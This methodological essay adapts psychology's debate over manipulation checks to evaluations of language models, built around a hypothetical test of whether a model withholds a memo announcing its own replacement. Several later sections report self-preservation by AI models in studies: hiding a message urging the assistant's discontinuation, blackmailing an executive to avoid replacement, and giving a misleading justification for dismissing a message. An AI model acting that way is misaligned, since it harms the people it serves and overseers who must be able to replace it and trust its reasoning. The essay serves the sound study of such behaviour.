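An attention check tests whether participants are reading. In a well-known version from *Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009), a question seems to ask which sports the participant plays, but its long explanation includes an instruction to ignore the listed sports and click on something else. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) reports that more than 30% of the participants failed this check, and that the experimental treatment affected only those who passed. Attention also varies within a survey. When other researchers spread four such questions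 over one survey, passing one correlated with passing another at only 0.38 to 0.46.

A factual check is a question about material in the experiment that tests whether participants noticed the content that matters. *No Harm in Checking* (2018) recommends these checks. In the memo experiment, the question might be which program the office will replace on Friday. Wilson and colleagues think such questions are less likely than trick questions to alter behaviour, especially at the end of a study, though by then the answers may not reflect what participants understood earlier.

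The third kind of check tests whether the intended state changed, often by asking participants to rate how anxious or angry they are. It is the only one of the three that tests the construct directly, since someone can pay close attention to a horror film, describe the plot correctly and feel no fear. Failing an attention or factual check is more informative than passing one, because a participant who never read the crucial sentence is unlikely to have reacted to it.

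It can be hard to tell which kind of check an experimenter has used. To make people feel that they lack control, psychologists often ask them to recall a time when they lacked it, and then ask how much control they had. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* points out that the answers may describe the remembered occasion rather than the participant's present state. A question meant to check that state would then only confirm that people had recalled the right sort of event. Similarly, a language model asked whether a memo threatens it may be describing the memo rather than its own state.

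### Schachter's experiments on anxiety

Stanley Schachter's research on anxiety and the wish for company, published in 1959, is a classic example of checking whether a manipulation produced the intended state. As Hauser and colleagues describe it, a stern experimenter in a white lab coat told participants that they would receive a series of electric shocks. Participants then filled out an anxiety scale, which was the manipulation check, before reporting how much they wanted to wait alone or with others. Schachter expected a more frightening description of the shocks to increase both anxiety and the wish for company.

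In Schachter's first experiment, the manipulation raised anxiety as he intended. In some of the follow-ups, it did not raise anxiety significantly overall, and many people who had heard the mild description were more anxious than some who had heard the frightening one. The randomly assigned groups did not differ significantly in their wish for company. Schachter then regrouped the participants by how anxious they said they were, and the anxious group had a significantly stronger wish for company.

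Wilson and colleagues find such an "internal analysis" useful and provocative, but it can't support a causal claim. Schachter randomly assigned which description each person heard, but not how anxious each person became. People who are easily frightened may also be more sociable, or more willing to admit to wanting company. By regrouping the participants by anxiety, Schachter turned his experiment into a correlational study.

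Even the successful first experiment leaves questions about the construct, because the anxiety scale could confirm that anxiety rose but not that anxiety was why people wanted company. A threat of shocks from a stern man in a lab coat could also make people angry, or curious about what the others had heard, and angry or curious people might well prefer to wait with others.

### How often experimenters check, and how they use the results

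Chester and Lasko (2021), in *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, coded 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of a leading journal, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Experimenters had devised the vast majority for the study at hand without validating them beforehand. Only a minority were pilot tested or came with a manipulation check. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* gives the share with a check as one third. Most of the checks were a single self-report question, supported only by its apparent relevance. Very few met the criteria for "true" validation.

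About 42% of the manipulations had no validity evidence, according to *An untested foundation*, a VCU News article from Chester's university. The researchers relied on face validity, meaning that the manipulations looked to them as though they should work. Without further evidence, nobody can say how many of them failed. The second model's approval of the memo pairs is also a judgment of face validity, since it shows only that the pairs looked right to one reader.

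Better checks would also have to cover unintended effects. Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021), in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, coded all 175 empirical studies from the 2018 issues of one section of the same journal. They found a check in 40% of the studies, or about half of the experiments. In 19% of the studies, researchers measured the intended construct but did not try to rule out unintended effects. They tried to do both in only 5%. The remaining checks tested only attention or memory, or made the desired answer obvious. The coders agreed 87% of the time on whether a study had a check, but agreed less often on its type.

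Some researchers exclude participants who fail a check, as Oppenheimer and colleagues recommended for attention checks. Wilson and colleagues consider this risky when the check comes after the manipulation, because people who fail may differ from those who pass. In the memo experiment, a tester might discard every version A run in which the target overlooked the announcement about itself. The A runs would then include only careful readings, while the B runs would still include careless ones, so a difference in withholding could come from the difference in care. Wilson and colleagues recommend keeping everyone in the main analysis and using exclusions only to see whether the result still holds without those participants.

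An analysis that keeps everyone measures the effect of the manipulation, which *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* distinguishes from the effect of the state that the manipulation is supposed to produce. Suppose that version A of the memo creates a sense of threat in 60% of runs and version B in none. The memo's effect on withholding is 24 − 12 = 12 percentage points, and the effect of the threat itself, in the runs where it occurs, is 12 / 0.6 = 20 points. But the second calculation assumes that the memo's wording affects withholding only through the threat, which is what the tester needs to establish.

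### Why a passed check leaves rival explanations open

In 1998 Harold Sigall and Judson Mills argued that experiments don't need manipulation checks. Sigall returned to the argument nearly 20 years later with new co-authors. Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, maintain that checks are usually uninformative and may hold back research. Their central argument runs roughly as follows:

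1. A treatment may change several constructs at once.
2. To conclude that the intended construct caused the outcome, the experimenter has to exclude the others.
3. A manipulation check measures only the intended construct.
4. A treatment that changed the intended construct and a rival would pass the check just as easily as one that changed the intended construct alone.
5. A passed check therefore can't exclude the rival.

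Fayant and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment on whether people agree more with a speaker they like. The experimenter describes the speaker to some students as fully committed to student activities and to others as only lightly committed, intending the first description to make her more likeable. Students who read the first description agree with her more and rate her as more likeable, so the manipulation passes its check. But the description may also have raised her apparent status or put the students in a better mood. Either effect could have increased agreement without changing the likeability ratings.

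Sigall and Mills also considered experiments whose results have no rival explanation. They argued that passing a manipulation check adds nothing in such cases, because there is no alternative to exclude, and that failing one does not overturn the result, because the check may be a poor measure. This part of the argument seems weaker. Experimenters rarely know that no rival explanation exists, only that they haven't thought of one, and an unexpected failure is a good reason to look harder.

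Sigall and Mills made an exception for experiments in which the treatment has no effect on the outcome. A passed manipulation check then suggests that the treatment changed the construct, so the hypothesis may be wrong. Fayant and colleagues doubt even this, because the check may have measured something that only accompanies the construct. But that concern applies to any psychological measure, and it is a reason to use a better check.

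Their stronger practical worry is overconfidence. They gave 101 researchers at a 2016 conference a summary of the likeability experiment, and half of the summaries mentioned a successful check. Of the researchers whose summary had no check, 71% said adding one would let them conclude that likeability caused the agreement. Only 40% of those whose summary reported a check thought it allowed this conclusion. Average confidence in the conclusion was slightly higher with a check (5.1 out of 10 against 4.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. About 78% of all respondents considered a manipulation check necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment. The survey shows how much researchers value checks, but it is weak evidence that a reported check misleads them.

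### How asking about a state can change it

Hauser and colleagues make a separate objection, which would apply even to a manipulation with no rival explanations. A question that measures a participant's anxiety may also affect the participant, by revealing what the experimenter is interested in or drawing attention to a feeling that would otherwise have stayed in the background.

The evidence they collect shows that a manipulation check can remove an effect or help create one. In one experiment, making people sad lowered their satisfaction with life in general, but not when the researchers first asked them about their feelings, presumably because the question led people to attribute their sadness to the experiment instead of their lives. In research on how the ease of remembering something affects judgment, several procedures produced the effect only when participants had first rated how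 easy the task was.

Attention checks can have side effects too. In a study by Hauser and Norbert Schwarz, participants who had passed a trick question spent longer on a later reasoning task and gave more reflective answers than participants who did the task first. Presumably, seeing the trick question had led participants to look for tricks in the task.

Even filming participants may change an experiment's result. A well-known experiment found that people rate cartoons as funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile. A large replication failed to find the effect, but its organisers had pointed a video camera at participants to check that they followed the instructions. A later study found the effect without the camera but not with it. The difference between those two results was not statistically significant by the usual standard, so it remains unclear whether the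 camera caused the replication to fail.

Experimenters can instead ask the manipulation-check question after measuring the outcome, but then the behaviour may affect the answer. Someone who has just punished a rival may no longer feel angry, and would fail the check even though anger caused the punishment. Someone who was never angry may infer from the punishment that they must have been, and pass.

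Hauser and colleagues describe a design that can measure how a manipulation check influences an experiment's results. The experimenter runs both versions of the manipulation with and without the check, making four groups. If the manipulation has the same effect on the outcome with the check as without it, the check probably did no harm. Researchers rarely use this design. Hauser and colleagues catalogued 614 empirical articles from five psychology journals. Of these, 204 included a manipulation check, and in 180 of those the check was verbal and always came at the same point in the procedure.

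### Alternatives, and the case for keeping checks

An experimenter can address the objection about asking by measuring the state unobtrusively. Hauser and colleagues suggest recording facial expressions, timing responses, or having participants write about an experience and counting how often they use "we" and "I". The objection about rival explanations needs a different remedy, because a frown, like a rating, can reflect more than one state.

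In *Making inferential leaps* (2022), Gruijters argues that manipulation checks are at best uninformative and may lead to weaker tests of a hypothesis. He proposes that researchers focus instead on how specific the manipulation is, how risky the theory's prediction is, whether they can cast doubt on alternative explanations, and which explanation is better overall.

Research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their beliefs, shows how such an approach can work without a check. In 1959 Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had participants spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning wooden pegs, and then persuaded them to tell the next person that the tasks were fun. Some received $20 for the lie and others a token sum. The researchers predicted that the poorly paid participants would come to believe the lie because they had no other good reason for telling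 it. As Wilson and colleagues recount, these participants later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than did the well-paid group or people who had not lied.

The prediction was risky, since one might easily expect a larger reward to make the experience more pleasant. Critics still doubted that dissonance was responsible and proposed other explanations, which led to further experiments. Robert Cohen, at Yale, used a very different manipulation. He paid students between 50 cents and $10 to write essays defending police conduct they thought was excessive, and the less he paid them, the more their attitudes shifted in favour of the police. Explanations that depend on wooden pegs or on lying to a stranger can't account for this result, though one that depends on small payments still might.

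Fiedler and colleagues reply that a check is still needed. The hypothesis that anxiety increases the wish for company predicts what will happen if anxiety rises, so an experiment whose treatment didn't raise anxiety hasn't tested it, whatever the participants did. They think a check matters most when an experiment fails to replicate, because without one nobody can tell whether the hypothesis is false or the treatment no longer works.

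Fiedler and colleagues also agree with critics that obvious questions can interfere with an experiment, that many published checks are poor, and that an experimenter need not repeat a successful check in every study. They propose a "diagnostic" check, which measures both the intended construct and its most plausible rivals. The manipulation should change the intended construct but none of the rivals. In one line of research, for example, thinking about death made people more politically conservative. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the real cause could be a more general sense of incompleteness, which interrupting people in the middle of a task might also produce. A check that measured only thoughts of death would miss this, but one that also measured incompleteness might detect it.

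Fayant and colleagues reject additional checks on rival constructs because nobody can think of and measure every alternative. That is true, but the same limit applies to their own recommendation to test alternatives through a series of experiments. Fiedler and colleagues concede that no check can be perfectly diagnostic and ask only that researchers exclude the rivals that matter for the theory. The two sides seem closer on this point than their language suggests. Gruijters also wants evidence that a manipulation is specific, and it is hard to see how researchers could get much of that evidence without measuring something besides the outcome.

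Researchers disagree about using checks to trace causes. Lench, Taylor and Bench (2014), in *An alternative approach to analysis of mental states in experimental social cognition research*, propose a procedure that they say strengthens the causal inference. As Hauser and colleagues summarise it, the researcher should show that the manipulation predicts both the check and the outcome, and that the check predicts the outcome. Hauser and colleagues object that the last link is only a correlation, as it was when Schachter regrouped his participants. Anything else that the manipulation changed and that varies with the answers to the check could produce the same pattern. Errors in measuring the state can also distort the estimate or even reverse its sign. The objection seems logically correct to me, though a check that failed to predict the outcome would still give the researcher a reason to worry.

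### Pilot tests

Critics and defenders of manipulation checks agree most about pilot tests. Before the main experiment, the researcher gives the treatment to a separate group of similar people and asks about their state. Participants in the main experiment never see the question, so it can't contaminate the outcome.

A pilot is also a convenient way to check for side effects. In *What Pilot Studies Can (and Cannot) Do for Validity in Psychological Research*, Seetahul, Elsherif and colleagues recommend measuring the intended construct alongside plausible alternatives and comparing the whole profile with what the theory predicts. A manipulation of anger, for example, might produce general arousal. They also suggest asking participants to think aloud or to guess what the study is about, which can expose misunderstandings that a rating scale would miss.

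The value of a pilot depends on who takes part and what they do. *Do Health Messages Come from Mars or Venus?* moved its checks into five pilot tests after a long questionnaire tired participants. In the first pilot, the five authors independently identified the theoretical idea behind each of their health messages and agreed perfectly. This is useful for catching clerical mistakes, but people who designed the messages can be expected to recognise what they had in mind. The second pilot used eight outside experts, which is better evidence that the messages express the intended ideas. Neither group's classifications could show how the messages affect the people who receive them.

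Pilot studies can also give misleading results if researchers keep adjusting a manipulation until it seems to work. If someone tries ten useless versions and accepts any that passes a test at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one will pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Selecting the version with the largest effect on behaviour may be worse because it can favour confounded versions, which change several constructs at once and so often have a larger effect than a version that changes only the intended one. Seetahul and colleagues call undisclosed tuning "manipulation hacking" and want researchers to report the versions that failed. They also warn that a small pilot may miss side effects that matter.

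### What each result supports

Some invented figures for the memo experiment show how much a check can contribute. In this example, the memo's wording did increase withholding, and three explanations are equally likely at first. The check detects a real increase in the sense of threat 90% of the time, and reports an increase 10% of the time when there is none.

| Explanation | Before the check | After a pass | After a fail |
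|---|---|---|---|
| The threat increased and caused the withholding | 33% | 47% | 9% |
| The threat increased, but something else caused the withholding | 33% | 47% | 9% |
| The threat did not increase, and something else caused the withholding | 33% | 5% | 82% |

A passed check is evidence that the manipulation changed the intended construct. It makes the intended explanation more likely only because it nearly rules out the explanation in which the threat never increased. The first two explanations remain equally likely, so even a perfect check of threat could not raise the probability of the intended explanation above 50%. Sigall and Mills were therefore right about the limit of a passed check, but "uninformative" is too strong unless the experimenter already had good reason to think the manipulation worked.

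A fail is strong evidence against the intended explanation if the check is as sensitive as this one. If the check detected a real increase only half the time, the intended explanation would still have a 26% chance of being right after a fail. The experimenter therefore needs to know how good the check is before abandoning the hypothesis. A fail also doesn't indicate what the "something else" might be.

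If the two versions had produced equal withholding, passing the check would suggest that such a threat has little effect on withholding, or that this one was too weak. Failing it would suggest that the experiment had never tested the hypothesis.

The tester has to measure a rival to separate the first two explanations. Suppose the rival is how upsetting the memo would be for the staff, and a second measure finds no difference in this between the versions. If that result has an 80% chance under the intended explanation and a 10% chance under each of the others, the probability of the intended explanation rises from 47% to 88%. The gain is that large only because the example assumes the tester measured the right rival.

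A pilot test can supply both measurements without disturbing the experiment, but its results apply only to participants like those in the pilot. Hauser and colleagues advise running it shortly before the main study, because words and fashions change and old materials may lose their effect. A pilot with human readers could show that people see the memo as a threat to the assistant, but not that the target does. Results from a pilot on one language model might not hold for its next version.

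## Whether the tested model registers the intended difference

Version A of the memo is meant to threaten the target model with replacement. A second model approved the memos, but nobody has checked whether the target interpreted version A as referring to itself.

### Four claims about one sentence

Suppose the target's instructions call it Alder, and version A contains the sentence "We will replace Alder on Friday." The tester's conclusion about self-preservation then depends on four claims:

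1. The text contains the cue. The sentence appears in every version A memo and in no version B memo.
2. Readers interpret the cue as intended. Anyone who reads the memo along with the target's instructions understands that the office plans to switch off the assistant handling it.
3. The target represents the cue. While it handles the memo, its internal activity carries the information that the office will replace it.
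4. The target's behaviour depends on that information. Without it, and with everything else unchanged, the target would withhold the memo less often.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. The sentence may be there, but readers may take Alder for an employee. Readers may understand it correctly, but the target, with 40 other emails in its queue, may treat the memo as text to pass on without recognizing that the name refers to itself. Or the target may recognize this and withhold the memo only because the news would upset the staff.

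Since upsetting news alone could produce the gap between 24% and 12%, that gap doesn't establish the third claim or the fourth.

A validator can settle the first claim, though a simple text search could often do so with less computation. The validator's approval is also evidence for the second claim, because the validator is a reader. Approval is only weak evidence for the third claim, because the tester has asked the validator to look for a threat, while the target is working through its email. This difference remains even if the same model does both jobs. Approval is no evidence for the fourth claim, because the validator hasn't observed the target's behaviour.

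The form of a cue can greatly affect how well a model uses it. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tested models on two kinds of strategic scenario, one in which the model had to work out what each player knew and one that listed this information. Most models chose much better moves with the list, although both kinds of scenario contained the same information. A validator checking only whether the information was present would have approved both.

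### Twelve factors in eleven environments

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute faced this problem in a very large experiment. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied what makes models act against human intentions or norms without being told to. They called this behaviour "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" because "misaligned" suggests that the model's values differ from people's, and their observations often allowed other explanations.

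The team built 11 environments from six basic scenarios. In one, a Slack assistant chooses which messages a chief executive sees, and can hide a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, a user asks the target to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the target can fail to send it. The others involve an email assistant that can leak secrets, a spam filter, a security analyst, and a reviewer of transcripts from copies of itself.

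They then varied 12 factors, except in a few cases where a factor didn't fit an environment. The first six are "strategic", meaning they affect how well unsanctioned behaviour would serve the target's goals.

| Factor | What varied |
|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the target's instructions give it a goal |
| Goal conflict | Whether people's plans conflict with the target's goal |
| Threat | Whether the company plans to replace the target, makes a milder threat or one to another AI, or makes no threat |
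| Action oversight | Whether a person will review the target's actions |
| Action efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve its purpose |
| Reasoning privacy | Whether people can supposedly read the target's reasoning |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | Five instructions, from encouraging creativity to forbidding deception and sabotage |
| Independence instruction | Five instructions, from acting alone to deferring to people |
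| Reasoning instruction | Six settings for how the target should think about the task |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material the environment contains |
| Date | Eight dates from July 2024 to April 2026 |
| Reasoning tag | Eight labels for marking off the target's reasoning |

A program filled templates with randomly chosen settings, picking each factor independently. The team reviewed the results by hand and with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to catch errors and departures from what they intended. That review mainly supports the first claim, that the cue is in the text.

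They ran 23 models from four developers and collected 628,653 samples. GPT-5 judged each sample against a written description of the relevant behaviour, which the team had revised until misclassifications were rare. It flagged unsanctioned behaviour in about 21% of the samples. That figure is a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the team had revised the environments to elicit it. They took precautions to keep these revisions from creating the effects they wanted to measure.

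### Reading the effects

The analysis uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, in which each factor multiplies the odds of unsanctioned behaviour:

P(unsanctioned) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − *c*₁(*F*₁) − … − *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂)))

Here *b* sets the baseline for a particular model and environment, *F*ᵢ is the setting of factor *i*, and *c*ᵢ(*F*ᵢ) is the contribution of that setting. Changing a factor from setting *x* to setting *y* multiplies the odds of a behaviour by the odds ratio, exp(*c*ᵢ(*y*) − *c*ᵢ(*x*)). A ratio of 1:1 means no effect. A ratio of 2:1 raises the probability of a behaviour from 1% to about 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%. In the memo experiment, the odds of withholding are 0.24/0.76 in version A and 0.12/0.88 in version B, for a ratio of about 2.3:1.

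The largest effects came from giving the target a goal, putting that goal in conflict with people's plans, telling it not to act against human wishes, and telling it how independently to act. To compare the two groups of factors, the team fitted the regression with only the strategic factors, only the other six, all 12, and none. They called the log-likelihoods, which measure how well each version fits the data, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. The share of the improvement due to strategic factors is then

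((*A* − *D*) + (*C* − *B*)) / (2(*C* − *D*)),

which averages what the strategic factors add when they come first and when they come last. This share was slightly over half overall, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It did not clearly rise or fall with the models' capability.

More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of that result came from the chip-purchase environment. Recent Claude models almost always sent the email there when goals didn't conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when they did, and asking counted as unsanctioned. When the team excluded this environment and three others with ambiguous behaviour, the effects of goals and goal conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

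The team also fitted a separate regression to each of the 253 combinations of model and environment to see how often each factor worked in the predicted direction. When goal instructions and goal conflicts had a statistically significant effect, it was in the predicted direction 92% of the time. Instructions about conduct were also fairly consistent. Threats and reasoning privacy were less consistent, and oversight and action efficacy were weaker still, with fewer significant effects in either direction.

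This consistency is some evidence that the targets registered the goal cues roughly as the team intended, since misread cues would probably not shift so many models in the same direction. The results for threats give less reason for confidence in the memo experiment, which relies on a threat.

### The weak effect of action efficacy

Action efficacy should best show whether a target misbehaves in order to bring about an outcome. In the ineffective version of the chip-purchase environment, the user's calendar shows a meeting with the email's recipient later that day, so failing to send the email would not keep the information from him. A target that wants to influence the purchase has less reason to withhold the email in this version.

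Efficacy had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as "some evidence against models being strongly consequence-driven", rather than driven by more prominent parts of the story. They caution that they don't know whether the models had beliefs about efficacy, or how well any such beliefs matched the intended settings, because they did not study this systematically. They also note that the efficacy cues tended to be subtle, like the calendar entry, while threats and goal conflicts often ran to several paragraphs.

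One transcript suggests that the first caveat is serious. Claude Opus 4, acting as the Slack assistant, dismissed a direct message asking the chief executive to cancel a wider rollout of the assistant. Its stated reason was that he would see the message anyway, but its instructions said that he would not see dismissed direct messages unless he searched his archive for them. Järviniemi and colleagues write that such justifications were "not particularly rare". They can't tell whether the model was confused, gave a reason other than its actual one, or was trying to mislead anyone who might read its reasoning. If it was confused, the third claim failed even though the text was clear.

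Suppose a target withholds the memo in 24% of runs when it believes that withholding will work, and in 12% when it believes that it won't. If the target registers the cue in every run, the odds ratio is 2.3:1. Now suppose it registers the cue in only a quarter of the runs where withholding won't work, and assumes in the rest that it will. The rate in that version is then 0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 24% = 21%, and the ratio falls to 1.2:1. A target whose behavior depends strongly on consequences, but which usually misses the cue, would look much like one whose behavior hardly depends on them.

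Accidents could also hide an effect. A target that overlooks a problem by mistake isn't pursuing a goal, so the efficacy cue gives it no reason to act differently. The transcript review and one of the security tasks produced about 45% of all unsanctioned samples, and Järviniemi and colleagues thought some cases in both environments might reflect confusion about the task or its consequences. Chance is a less likely explanation for the weak overall effect, since the ineffective setting made up 15% of the sampling plan, or roughly 94,000 samples.

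The Claude 4.5 models noticed the cue to some extent. It changed how often they remarked that they might be in a test, by about as much as goal conflict did. This doesn't show whether they believed their actions would be ineffective.

A check on the target would have narrowed these possibilities. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of groups of interacting models, tested whether an added instruction increased "protective" language. In earlier experiments with Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction had raised the relevant measure by a factor of 1.63 in Japanese and 2.41 in English, but it did not do so reliably for GPT-4o-mini or a Qwen model. The researchers kept the data and acknowledged that the instruction might not have influenced those two models at all. Without the check, they could easily have assumed that the Llama result applied to both. But the check counted words in the targets' output,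 so it could not distinguish a target that missed the instruction from one that registered it and responded as before.

### Asking a copy of the target

The simplest way to find out how the target understood a scenario is to ask it. Psychologists have no ideal moment to ask such a question, but a tester of language models can copy the conversation just before the target acts, ask the question in the copy, and let the original continue. For the chip purchase, the tester might ask whether the recipient will learn of the user's concerns today if the target doesn't send the email.

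The copy matters because a check question in the original conversation could act as a reminder, prompting the thought it is meant to detect. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested models on short stories about what people know and what they will do next. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, recognised the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. When the prompt included a reminder of the mental state, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 63.2%.

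The same results show a serious limitation of check questions, which is that a model can answer them correctly and still not use the information when it answers about behaviour. Llama's 28.9% on the behaviour questions is worse than guessing, since there were only two possible answers, so some other tendency was apparently outweighing what it knew. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of question depends on the task, though. On another set of stories in the study, it ranged from 8.5 points to a slight reversal across the three tested models.

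The same problem appears when a model chooses its own actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes agents that move around a small world of walls, keys and doors. Researchers showed a model the same state from which it had chosen a move and asked it up to 38 questions about that state. In three of the examples, the model correctly reported that the direction it had chosen was blocked. A tester who saw only those answers would conclude that the model had taken the wall into account.

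An answer may also describe a belief that didn't exist until the model was asked about it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises this objection to a guessing-game study in which researchers branched the conversation at several points and asked a model what secret it had chosen. They interpreted changes in the answers as changes in a hidden belief, but the model might have had no settled secret and produced different answers as the conversation grew. Similarly, a target asked whether the office will replace it may work out the answer for the first time in the copy, while the original never does.

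Indirect questions seem better. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses follow-up questions whose answers should depend on whether the model believes an earlier claim. In the memo experiment, the tester could ask the copy to plan next week's email rota. If it gives itself shifts after Friday, it probably hasn't registered the news, even if it can repeat it on request.

A tester can also check whether the target's stated beliefs fit its actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives in one context with the actions it chooses in another. If the probabilities capture everything the model knows about the situation, then among cases with the same stated probability, its actions should not vary with the truth. If a target gives a 50% chance that staff will see a withheld memo in every scenario, yet withholds it mainly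 in the scenarios where they really won't, it must be using information that its answers leave out. Passing the test does not show that the answers are complete, because the actions of a target that ignores consequences altogether would not vary with the truth either.

### Reading the target's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can expose a misunderstanding that the tester hadn't thought to ask about. In one chip-purchase transcript from Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 notes that the user's preferred chips would mean the end of Beam, the company's AI product. It describes Beam as "an AI assistant (like me, apparently)". If the tester had meant Beam to be the target, this remark would be good evidence that the threat had missed. (Some versions in the study deliberately threaten a different AI.)

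Written reasoning is less useful for confirming that a cue worked. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends reading it during pilot tests but treating it only as a provisional clue, because models can produce explanations that don't reflect how they reached an answer. The Slack assistant's mistaken remark about direct messages could be such an explanation. A threat may also have affected the behaviour even if the reasoning never mentions it.

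### Measuring internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for the information directly. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activity whether some property is present. Outside researchers can do this only with models whose weights are public, and four of the 23 models in the efficacy experiment have public weights.

Anthropic has used related methods in a scenario very similar to the memo experiment. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across emotions to get a pattern for each one, such as desperation. To reduce the influence of features unrelated to emotion, they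 also removed from these patterns the main directions in which activity varied on emotionally neutral text.

They then applied the patterns to an email assistant that learns that its company will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the desperation pattern spiked as the model considered how little time it had left and decided on blackmail. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Artificially strengthening the desperation pattern raised the rate, and strengthening a calm pattern lowered it. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

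This is much stronger evidence than a correct answer to a check question, because the researchers changed the internal state and the behaviour changed with it. It still isn't enough for the memo experiment, because the desperation pattern also became active when the model read the executive's desperate emails about the affair. Activity during a memo could therefore reflect the staff's distress instead of a threat to the target. Strengthening a pattern also shows that it can change behaviour, but not how much of the behaviour it explains in an ordinary run.

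A probe can mislead whether it succeeds or fails. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a probe for nouns and verbs may only identify particular words. A probe trained on version A and version B memos might likewise detect only the name Alder. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one safeguard, which is to train a second probe on random labels for the same words. If the second probe does equally well, the first may only have memorised words. When a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a simple classifier can't recover, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

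Even an accurate probe supports only the third claim. To test the fourth, researchers can remove the information from the target's internal activity and measure whether the behaviour changes. In the memo experiment, they would remove the representation of the target's own replacement during version A. If withholding fell from 24% to about 12% and the target still handled other emails normally, the threat of replacement would probably explain the difference.

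Experiments of this kind are hard to do in realistic settings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible reasons why a model that answers questions about others' beliefs may fail to act on those beliefs: it lacks the ability, it has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted, or its internal representations don't influence its actions. The decisive experiment would alter the represented beliefs while the model plays a cooperative card game such as Hanabi, without asking it about beliefs. The book's discussion reports no such experiment.

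### Graded doses of the cue

Most manipulations have two settings, but a tester can learn more by varying the strength of a cue while keeping the text almost the same. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with a message from a user who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the pattern for "afraid" became more active and the pattern for "calm" less so. In one comparison, they changed only the first digit of the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. The model's early layers showed no clear difference, but in later layers the pattern for "terrified" was stronger at the higher dose, evidently because the model had combined the number with its context.

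In the memo experiment, the office might replace the target for an hour, a month or permanently. To vary action efficacy, staff might find a withheld memo within a minute, within a week or never. The tester could ask a copy of the target about the consequences at each level. If its answers change with the level but the target's behaviour doesn't, the cue was probably not too subtle, and the null result is much better evidence that efficacy doesn't affect this target's behaviour. If the answers don't change either, the tester should rewrite the cue before drawing any conclusion.

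A steady rise in withholding would make it less likely that the result is an accident of wording, but it wouldn't exclude a rival explanation that also grows with the dose. For example, staff may find a permanent replacement more upsetting than a temporary one. A real effect also doesn't have to rise steadily. When Anthropic's researchers moderately strengthened a model's pattern for anger, blackmail increased. At high strength, the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage, which a judge that counted only blackmail would have recorded as an improvement.

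### When the output changes for another reason

In the psychology review *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) argues that experiments on language models have to meet two standards of validity, one for what a score means and one for what caused a result. Both standards apply to a withheld memo, because the tester treats it as a measurement of self-preservation and as an effect of the threat.

Lin's main example is an experiment on social pressure with the prompt "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?" Suppose this makes the model agree more often. In people, conformity can come from wanting to belong, protecting one's status or avoiding exclusion. The model may agree simply because agreement often follows such sentences in its training data. The prompt would then have changed the output without engaging the mechanism the experimenter named.

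A model may also infer more from a cue than the tester intended. Lin describes a study in which researchers raised a product's price from $5 to $8. The model apparently inferred that competitors' prices and other market conditions had also changed. Its simulated customers at first became more likely to buy as the price rose. Telling the model what the experiment was changing restored a plausible pattern, but such an explanation may alter the behaviour under study. A target that reads about its replacement might similarly infer that the office is in financial trouble.

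Requiring a human mechanism would be too strict for safety testing. A developer has reason to worry about a model that reliably sabotages its replacement, even if nothing inside it resembles a fear of death. Lin allows for such cases by proposing "computational analogs", which keep a construct's role in a theory without assuming that models work like people. The objection is still useful in one respect, since the behaviour should depend on what the cue means and not merely on its wording.

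A tester can examine this by crossing the manipulation with variations that shouldn't matter, as Lin recommends in the workflow article. Some memos could announce the target's replacement without the usual vocabulary, for example, by saying that another company's system will handle all email from Friday. Others could use "replace", "shut down" and "delete" about a printer. If withholding depends on the vocabulary, the original result provides little evidence about self-preservation. If it depends on the target's fate across many wordings, familiar phrases become a much less plausible explanation.

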